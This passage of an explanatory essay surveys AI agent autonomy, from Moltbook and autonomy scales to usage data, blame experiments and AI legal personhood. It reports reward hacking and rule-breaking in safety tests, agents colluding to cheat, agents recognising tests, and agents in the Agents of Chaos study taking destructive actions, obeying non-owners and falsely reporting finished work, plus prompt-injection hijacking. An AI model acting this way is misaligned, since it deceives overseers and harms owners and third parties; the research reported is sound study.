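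Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, looks like a much larger version of the same experiment. Its agents have discussed topics such as consciousness and their relationships with their owners. It is hard to know who started these conversations, because an owner who wants attention can tell an agent to post something profound about being a machine, and readers will see only the agent's name.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to distinguish human prompting from the agents' scheduled activity. Software wakes many of the agents at regular intervals, as the half-hourly timer does for OpenClaw agents, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, the study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 29, 31 and 30 minutes give a score close to zero, while gaps of 2 minutes, 5 hours and 10 minutes give a score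 well above 1. The study treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of automatic scheduling and scores above 1 as a sign of human intervention. It excludes comments because agents write them in response to others.

A regular posting rhythm can suggest that no person is at the keyboard, but it can't show that the agent chose the subject, because its owner may have chosen it weeks earlier. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook agents run on files in which people set out the agents' beliefs, personality and rules for posting. It concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous" and work more like a "programmable persona". How much the owner decides varies. A file that just says to post about anything interesting leaves a good deal to the model.

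Some of the accounts may not belong to language models. *When Agents Talk* found that people had got around the site's checks to post large amounts of spam. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by one account in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. No person could keep up that rate, but a simple script could. The researchers didn't confirm that every account was non-human, and they had no similar human forum to compare the posts with.

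Asking the agents doesn't help much either. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) put standard questions to a number of them, and one replied that Moltbook is where it says things it "can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". The reply sounds candid, but an owner's instructions could produce the same answer, and the study is about how people keep their agents' output from becoming repetitive. Moltbook shows that agents can keep a conversation going without someone prompting every post, but it is poor evidence that they decide what they want to talk about.

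### Cheating to get a good score

The most common unrequested behaviour is what researchers call *reward hacking*, where a system gets a good score without doing the job that the score was supposed to measure. For example, if the owner of the email agent tells it to get the number of unread messages down to zero, it might mark them all as read even though nobody has answered them.

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, included reward hacking in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests launched in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes,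 though it also does private testing for AI companies.

A gap this wide suggests that capable language models don't inevitably cheat, and that developers can train a model to cheat much less. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, says that anyone hosting an open model themselves wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". If "by default" means how a model behaves as released, the answer differs from one model to the next.

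If a model recognises tests, a low rate may understate how often it cheats. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody can tell from the 0.8% rate how often the model would cheat if it was sure that nobody was checking.

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or other material the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The owner of a hijacked agent might think it had developed a goal of its own when the attacker had given it that goal. Investigators should rule this out before concluding that nobody gave the agent its goal.

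The usual explanation for the cheating tests is that people gave the system a goal and it found a bad way to meet it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same thing in tests of computer security skills. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the test or did something the rules explicitly banned. All five leading models cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI thinks its figures are, if anything, too low, because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

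Breaking an explicit rule is worse than misunderstanding a vague one, but these models broke the rules to reach the goal they had been given, so the finding is about their means, not their goals. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit justification in the model's reasoning, which suggests that models often treat the trick as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name, has long warned about goals that designers didn't intend.

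A more troubling possibility is that reward training has taught some models to pursue a high score for its own sake. That would be a goal nobody intended, although training caused it. Gray Swan's rates can't distinguish this from a bad choice of means, because in both cases the model does whatever raises the score. Researchers could test for the difference by telling the model that exploiting the hidden flaw in the scoring will give its user a useless result, or by adding a second score unrelated to the task. A model that was only trying to help and had misread the instructions should not pursue the points in either case. If a model still pursued them, a misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

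Evidence from outside such tests is scarce, but some comes from a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on an assigned test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents had risked failing their own task to help the others. This is hard to explain as a means to the goal each agent had been given.

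## How much deployed systems decide without a person

An agent that cheats on a test can do only as much harm as its permissions allow, and people set those. With different permissions, the same model might draft one email for its owner to check or answer a whole inbox overnight. Many researchers therefore now ask how autonomous an AI system is in a particular job, instead of whether it is autonomous.

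This approach is older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Carmakers and regulators later adopted a six-level scale for self-driving cars, numbered from zero to five. At level 4, a car needs no driver under specific conditions, so the same car may need one on a different road.

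Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging from a deployment, shaped by the model, the product's design and the user's supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) call it a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. They distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it could work all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that asks before using them has more agency and less autonomy.

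### Scales of autonomy

Feng and his co-authors define five levels of autonomy by what the user still does. In their example, the model, the tools and the request are the same at every level, and the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the agent leads, and the user comments on its plan and drafts. At level 4, the agent returns to the user only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At level 5, the user can watch but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

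Two other scales borrow from the one for cars. One is in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. The other is in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, by Mirsky (2025), who is interested in machines as teammates.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone | Mirsky: an example |
|---|---|---|---|
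| 0 | (none) | Nothing | A factory arm repeats fixed motions |
| 1 | Operator | One task | A grammar checker suggests corrections |
| 2 | Collaborator | Several tasks, with a person ready to take over | A robotic vacuum cleans but needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Consultant | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
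| 4 | Approver | Everything, in certain circumstances | A warehouse robot runs the stock, and supervisors can override it |
| 5 | Observer | Everything | A digital agronomist runs a farm's planting and harvesting |

The rows don't quite match. The AI Agent Index, a survey of products on the market, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to Feng's level 2. So "a level 3 agent" means little unless the speaker names the scale.

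None of the three covers autonomy over goals in much detail below the top level. Mirsky thinks good teammates should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. The dog is still serving the standing purpose people gave it, to keep its handler safe. At level 5, a system has no instructions left to override, so disobeying would mean rejecting its purpose.

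For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy is only one of four dimensions. *Efficacy* is how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. A system in a simulation scores lower than one that influences the world through people, which scores lower than one that moves physical objects. *Goal complexity* rises from a single simple aim to many subgoals that the system has to balance, and at the highest level the system can also generate goals of its own. *Generality* runs from one task to everything a human mind can do. They rate four systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension:

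| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets the same score for autonomy as Claude with tools, although it can't affect anything except a game of Go, so autonomy alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. Both language models in the table are old, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a profile to change whenever someone gives a model new tools or puts it in a new setting.

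In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) also prefers a profile of agency to a single score. The profile has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Dung is willing to say that one system has more agency than another in some respects and less in others, without deciding which has more overall.

Dung defines autonomy and efficacy differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, so they reach different results even though they agree about what ChatGPT does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit ChatGPT-3.5 with partial autonomy because it composes its answers by itself. Dung requires even a minimally autonomous system to be able to start acting by itself, and ChatGPT waits for a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give ChatGPT-3.5 some efficacy because its answers influence what people think and do. Dung gives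 a plain language model none, because a person has to act on the text before anything changes. Harari, who worries about drivers in Seoul following an app, would presumably want influence to count.

### What the companies mean by an agent

The companies that sell these systems also differ on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a language model to "dynamically direct" its own processes and use of tools.

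OpenAI defines an agent by what the customer gets, and Anthropic defines it by what controls the steps. Suppose a program has a model summarise each incoming email and then draft a reply, which the program sends. The customer has handed over a task and needn't be there, so this seems to be an agent in OpenAI's sense. It isn't one in Anthropic's sense, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps. A model that chooses its own steps but has to wait for permission at each one fits Anthropic's definition fairly well, but is hard to call independent.

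In its study of autonomy in practice, Anthropic defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A chat assistant that can run code therefore counts as an agent. This definition is sensible for counting because Anthropic can see tool calls but often can't see what its customers have built around them. But the study's figures for "agents" include some systems that decide very little.

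### The chat assistant and the email agent

The chat assistant from set-up (b), which drafts a note for someone else to send, is at level 1 on Feng's scale because the user decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. It is also at level 1 on Mirsky's scale, alongside the grammar checker.

The email agent in set-up (c) is harder to classify. Its owner has told it to answer routine messages and flag anything odd, then gone to bed. The owner only has to deal with what it flags, so the agent is at about level 4 on Feng's scale. If it never flagged anything and the owner could only read the log, it would be at level 5.

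On Mirsky's scale, a level 3 system has to decide when to hand control back to a person. The instruction to flag anything odd therefore puts the agent at level 3 only if the agent can tell which messages are odd. If it answers a fraudster who is pretending to be its owner, it is at level 2.

The two scales give different ratings because Feng's describes an arrangement between a person and a machine, while Mirsky's also requires the machine to have a certain skill. An owner can move the email agent up Feng's scale in a minute by changing a setting, but that won't move it up Mirsky's. An agent that ranks high on Feng's scale and low on Mirsky's ought to worry people, because it has been trusted with decisions about its own limits that it can't make well.

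### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, is a study of six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine and could run any command there, in some cases with administrator privileges. The agents talked to their owners, other people and sometimes one another on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers used them and tried to break them, for instance by impersonating people or hiding instructions in documents.

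Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information and took destructive actions on their own machines. Some got caught in loops that used up computing resources, and some passed unsafe habits or defamatory claims on to other agents. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program, and it never properly checked that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a job when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

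The agents got some things right. For example, they refused to help forge an email and resisted an attempt at manipulation. Unusually, one set up an email service by itself over several hours, working through a series of wrong assumptions.

The study doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for them and needed only one example to show that a weakness exists. But the test wasn't unfair, since a public email address also attracts people looking for weaknesses.

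Shapira and her co-authors, who include Mirsky, rate the agents at level 2, the third of six levels. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files without help, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should leave a decision to the owner. Although they kept asking for detailed instructions, they fell short of level 3, which requires an agent to keep track of its own limits and hand over before it does damage, rather than just get stuck and wait.

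We can judge how much these agents decided in at least three ways: by their ability, their permissions and their use. They could do some impressive things and had permission to do almost anything on their machines, but in practice people started most of what they did. Researchers have measured the three separately for other systems and found that they don't rise and fall together.

### What the products allow

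*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of permissions. It uses Feng's scale to classify 30 prominent agents that were on the market at the end of 2025.

Chat products mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, since they do one batch of work and then wait for the next message. Agents that control a web browser operate at levels 4 and 5. Once someone gives Perplexity's Comet a task, for example, it is hard to step in before it finishes. On business platforms, an employee sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, where an event such as a new email starts it and nobody is involved. The email agent in set-up (c) is therefore a fairly ordinary product.

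One product can also cover most of the scale. ChatGPT Agent answers questions at level 1 and carries out actions on websites at level 4 in the same chat window, so users may not realise which requests will have consequences. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which people hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

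Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that act by themselves had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms can only stop every agent at once. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or told them only when they had hit a limit.

These findings come from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with companies, only four of which sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved, so they may have missed stop buttons that aren't documented or counted ones that don't work. The documents also describe defaults that don't always apply. For example, HubSpot's agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

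*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* suggests scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it. This would catch some of what the documents miss, and it avoids the risk of testing the agent by running it. Feng and colleagues reply that code can't show how the person and the agent interact. For example, two companies could install identical software, but only one might have somebody read every message before it goes out.

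### What the models can do

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, which tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates how long a task, measured by the professionals' time, the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a model from 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

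METR says the two hours measure how long a person would need for the task, not how long GPT-5 could work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish several times faster than a person. GPT-5's success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

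METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

Even a reliable estimate would leave out much that matters to the owner of an email agent. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work, and they also score substantially lower when graded on the quality of the whole job. A 50% success rate is also a low standard, since nobody would keep an email agent that got half its replies wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that in many settings it matters whether a system succeeds every time.

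Feng and colleagues propose a test that would link ability and autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't do well enough, a person helps, at first only by approving or rejecting its actions and then by giving advice, until it passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. This would be useful to know before buying an agent, but it measures how much supervision the agent needs, not how much it gets. The OpenClaw agents would presumably have needed plenty of help to pass, so their level would have been low, but their owners could still have left them running all night.

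### What people leave to them

The most detailed figures on use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Part of it covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The study measures how long each *turn* lasts, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have become much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people were coming to trust the tool with more, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

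The company supports this by comparing METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, nearly five hours, with the length of these very long turns, about 42 minutes. It admits that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap is probably much smaller than it looks, because a model that works five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person five hours in one hour.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt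 more because they attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. This looks closer to Mirsky's level 3 than anything the OpenClaw agents did. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or failing to ask the important ones.

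The other part of the study covers nearly a million tool calls by customers who build their own products on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were less involved in complex tasks, where 67% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

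Claude rated groups of similar tool calls in these data from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. One group, in which email agents monitored an inbox and alerted people to urgent messages, scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Another, which retrieved patients' medical records, scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only a few groups scored high on both. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

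Claude made all these judgements. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes reported a person where there wasn't one, for example when the "user message" was a text for the agent to analyse. So the true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. But a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. About half of the calls were for software engineering, where it is unusually easy to test whether the result works, so the figures may not hold for law or medicine.

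These figures also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic warns that the patterns may shift as models improve and more people use them. They were already shifting inside the company between August and December 2025, when Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled and the average number of times a person stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A company that builds Claude is likely to rely on it sooner than a hospital or a bank would, but the figures probably still understate how much people leave to these systems now.

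### Supervision on paper

Researchers distinguish a person *in* the loop, who takes part in the decisions, from a person *on* the loop, who watches and can step in. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) think hospitals should choose between the two based on how reliable the system is and how much harm it could do. A system that might adjust a patient's medication needs closer attention than one that books appointments.

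Both arrangements can exist in name only. Feng and colleagues worry about users at level 4 who approve whatever appears on the screen. They add that an agent with its own aims could exploit this by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions.

Suppose the email agent asks its owner to approve 300 messages a day. At ten seconds each, that takes 50 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long enough to check whether an attachment is confidential. After a week, the owner would probably click "yes" without reading. Neither the AI Agent Index nor Anthropic's data records how long a person spends on each approval. In the Index, this product would count as one that requires approval, and in Anthropic's data, each message would probably count as having a person involved.

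This makes the rise in automatic approval harder to interpret. Users who leave it off but click "yes" every time have stopped checking each action, just like users who turn it on, yet they appear in the data as careful supervisors. Real scrutiny may therefore have fallen by less than the figures suggest, because there was less of it to begin with.

Measuring how many mistakes people catch would be more informative. The owner of an email agent could have a colleague slip a few bad replies among the drafts and count how many go unnoticed.

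## Who is held responsible, and whether AI can be a legal person

If one of those bad replies gets through and costs a customer money, the customer will want to know who is to blame. The owner wrote the instructions, the model wrote the reply, and a company trained the model. How ordinary people divide the blame matters to the law because judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

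### The bank hack that nobody ordered

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied this in five experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. All five use versions of an invented story in which a man, Henry Brown, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

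The participants were English speakers in Britain and the United States who signed up online. They rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each of them. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

The 50 participants in the first experiment rated the AI 80.4 as a cause and Brown 42.2, and the ratings for blame were similar. When they explained their answers, they mentioned intention and foresight most often, followed by the AI's autonomy.

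In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank. In another, he asked only for money and left the method to the AI. In the third, he asked for nothing but told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and it decided by itself to seek power and to hack the bank for the money.

| Who chose what | AI as cause | Brown as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Brown |
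|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the hacking was the AI's idea, participants blamed the AI more than Brown. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The AI's choice of means was enough to shift the blame, although Jang and many philosophers think it matters a great deal whether a system sets its own goals. So a company that wanted people to blame its product would only have to point out that nobody told the product how to do the job, which is true of most agents on the market.

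The experiment doesn't rule out a small difference. With just over 50 people in each group, a real gap of about ten points in the AI's rating could have gone undetected, though that would still be smaller than the 17-point rise between the first two versions. The third version is also a little muddled, because participants read that Brown's remarks had triggered the AI's pursuit of power. Still, Brown's score of 48 as a cause is striking, given that he asked for nothing.

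### Swapping the roles and adding a developer

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank, the 78 people who read that version rated him about 84 as a cause and the AI 56. When the AI told him only to make money and he thought of the hacking himself, another 82 people rated him 93 and the AI 27.

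People therefore tend to blame whoever thought of the crime, but they judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice. Brown scored 93 for deciding to hack the bank, while an AI scored 79.5. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, Brown scored higher in both roles. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little choice, but think a man could have refused. That seems plausible, though real chatbots do refuse some requests.

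The fourth experiment, with another 160 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer knew from its own tests that the system could find ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown 86 as a cause, the developer 78 and the AI 54. In the other version, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping, and the developer hadn't tested the system properly. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally in this version, and Brown far lower.

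Adding the developer hardly changed people's ratings of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of Brown, even though leaving the AI unsupervised ought to have made him look worse. Part of this drop may come from a change in the story, since the versions in the second experiment mentioned Brown's political campaign and the versions with a developer didn't. The first experiment also left out the campaign, and Brown's score there was already low, at 42.

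The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had ordered the hacking, he scored 88.7, and the two parts scored 51.8 and 56.7, which don't differ significantly from each other. When he had asked only for money, the tool scored 78.4, the model 68.7 and Brown 25.0, about half his score when the AI was a single system. A defendant could take advantage of this by describing the software as a long chain of components, without changing anything about what he did.

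It is also odd that people blamed the tool more than the model. In an ordinary agent loop, the surrounding software mostly carries out the instructions in the model's output, so an engineer might well blame the model.

The participants had nothing at stake and judged only one dramatic crime. They also read as fact that the AI had "autonomously" decided to rob a bank, whereas in a real lawsuit the two sides would probably argue for months about what the system did and why. Nobody asked the participants who should pay, and a person could give the AI 80 out of 100 for blame and still expect the developer to compensate the bank, since the AI has no money. Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the fear that autonomous AI will leave nobody responsible, because people kept blaming the humans as well. Participants did keep blaming the developer, but Brown's rating fell sharply when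 the hacking was the AI's idea.

### Does the word "agent" move the blame?

Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI did, so their study doesn't test whether Margaryan is right to worry about the word "agent". To test that, researchers need to keep the events the same and change only the description.

In a 2020 study by Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan, participants read a story about a valuable picture made with AI. The story described the AI as a tool to some and as an agent to others, and the wording changed how they divided credit and responsibility among the people involved. In a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which Carro and Lagnado cite, people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

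This gives Margaryan some support. But Harari hopes the word will make people wary, and neither the art experiment nor the bank story tested whether it makes them want stricter rules. Someone might blame a company less for what its "agent" did and, for the same reason, want the government to keep such agents out of banks.

### The airline's chatbot

Courts deciding who pays have so far shown little interest in blaming the software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

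Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

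The claim that the chatbot was a separate entity was Rivers's reading of a rather thin argument, though news reports often present it as Air Canada's own words. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers as part of their job. So Rivers could decide the case without settling whether a chatbot is an agent.

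The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a question. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it the month ChatGPT came out, so it probably wasn't a modern language model.

Judges in later American cases have also focused on the companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant said that Workday's software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was acting as the employers' agent, because they had handed over part of their hiring to the company.

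In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including claims that treat the app as a defective product. Both cases were about what companies owed to the people their software affected, though neither ruling decided who was right on the facts.

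### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law had a term for autonomous software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly every US state, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it.

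Suppose the email agent accepts an offer of $5 for a textbook that its owner had listed at $50. The owner can't get out of the contract just by saying he was asleep. He might get out of it if the buyer knew the price was a mistake or had tricked the agent.

An electronic agent isn't an agent in the usual legal sense, because it can't owe its owner any duties. The drafters' comments describe it as a tool with no will of its own, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated that AI might one day go beyond its programming, and left it to the courts to adapt the law. A program can therefore be an "agent" in the text of the law and a "tool" in the official commentary without contradiction, because the same person is liable under either term.

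Judging a program's actions by what a person knew and intended works best when that person wrote the program's rules. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the firm sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the firm had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. A program can't know anything in the relevant sense, so the judges asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote it. They found that he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake, and the firm won.

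Nobody writes a language model's offers in advance, so a court might find nothing relevant in what the programmer had in mind. It would probably have to consider the owner's instructions instead, and whether it was sensible to let the system make offers unsupervised.

### Companies, rivers and gods

All of these rules assume that a person or a company is responsible for the software. Harari asked the audience at Davos what would happen if nobody were. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, he thinks AIs obviously aren't persons, but he treated whether the law should make them legal persons, which can own property and sue, as a separate question. Companies are legal persons in many countries. New Zealand has given this status to rivers, and India to certain gods.

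Harari argued that this has been a legal fiction until now. When a company buys another company or a god files a lawsuit, human executives or trustees make the decision. An AI could make such decisions itself, and he expects that AIs will soon be able to manage a bank account, go to court and run a corporation without human executives or shareholders.

He also asked what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as legal persons and those AIs started companies. These countries might have to admit businesses whose financial products no human understands, or cut themselves off from the American financial system. He thinks leaders need to decide now because, in his view, AI accounts have already acted as persons on social media for a decade without anyone deciding to allow it.

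Harari is right that this would be a new kind of legal person. But being able to do a company's work doesn't entitle a system to the company's legal status. When a human manager runs a company, the bank account still belongs to the company. Likewise, an AI could make every decision for a business while the law treated the AI's actions as the owner's.

The usual argument for recognizing an AI as a legal person is that it could then own property and carry insurance, so people it harmed would have something to claim against even when no human had been careless. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Many experts in robotics and law objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use this status to avoid paying. Legislators could instead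 require owners to buy insurance, which would provide most of the benefit without creating a new legal person.

In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws don't necessarily stop an AI from running a company that is itself a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has long argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that gives software control of its decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the software in charge. It is doubtful that a court would accept this arrangement, but a ban on AI personhood doesn't directly address it.

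### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has considered openly permitting something similar. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. A week later, Milei described "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times. AI agents or robots would run them, and human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

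Article 14 of the bill, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Such a company must pay from its own assets for any damage its systems cause. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires say in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* that the original text also allowed AI agents to sit on the board. The legal person would still be the company, and a program such as ChatGPT would gain no rights.

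The bill also leaves people a larger role than Milei's article suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that a company could exist with no shareholders. That seems to conflict with Article 1 of the government's draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), which defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business. Those persons needn't be human, because one company can own another, but that leaves the question of who owns the parent company.

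The bill's most autonomous form is a company whose rules run as code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Even this company needs a human representative and a human founder who is personally liable for its obligations while it is being set up. The founder's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so it gives them little protection against what the software does later.

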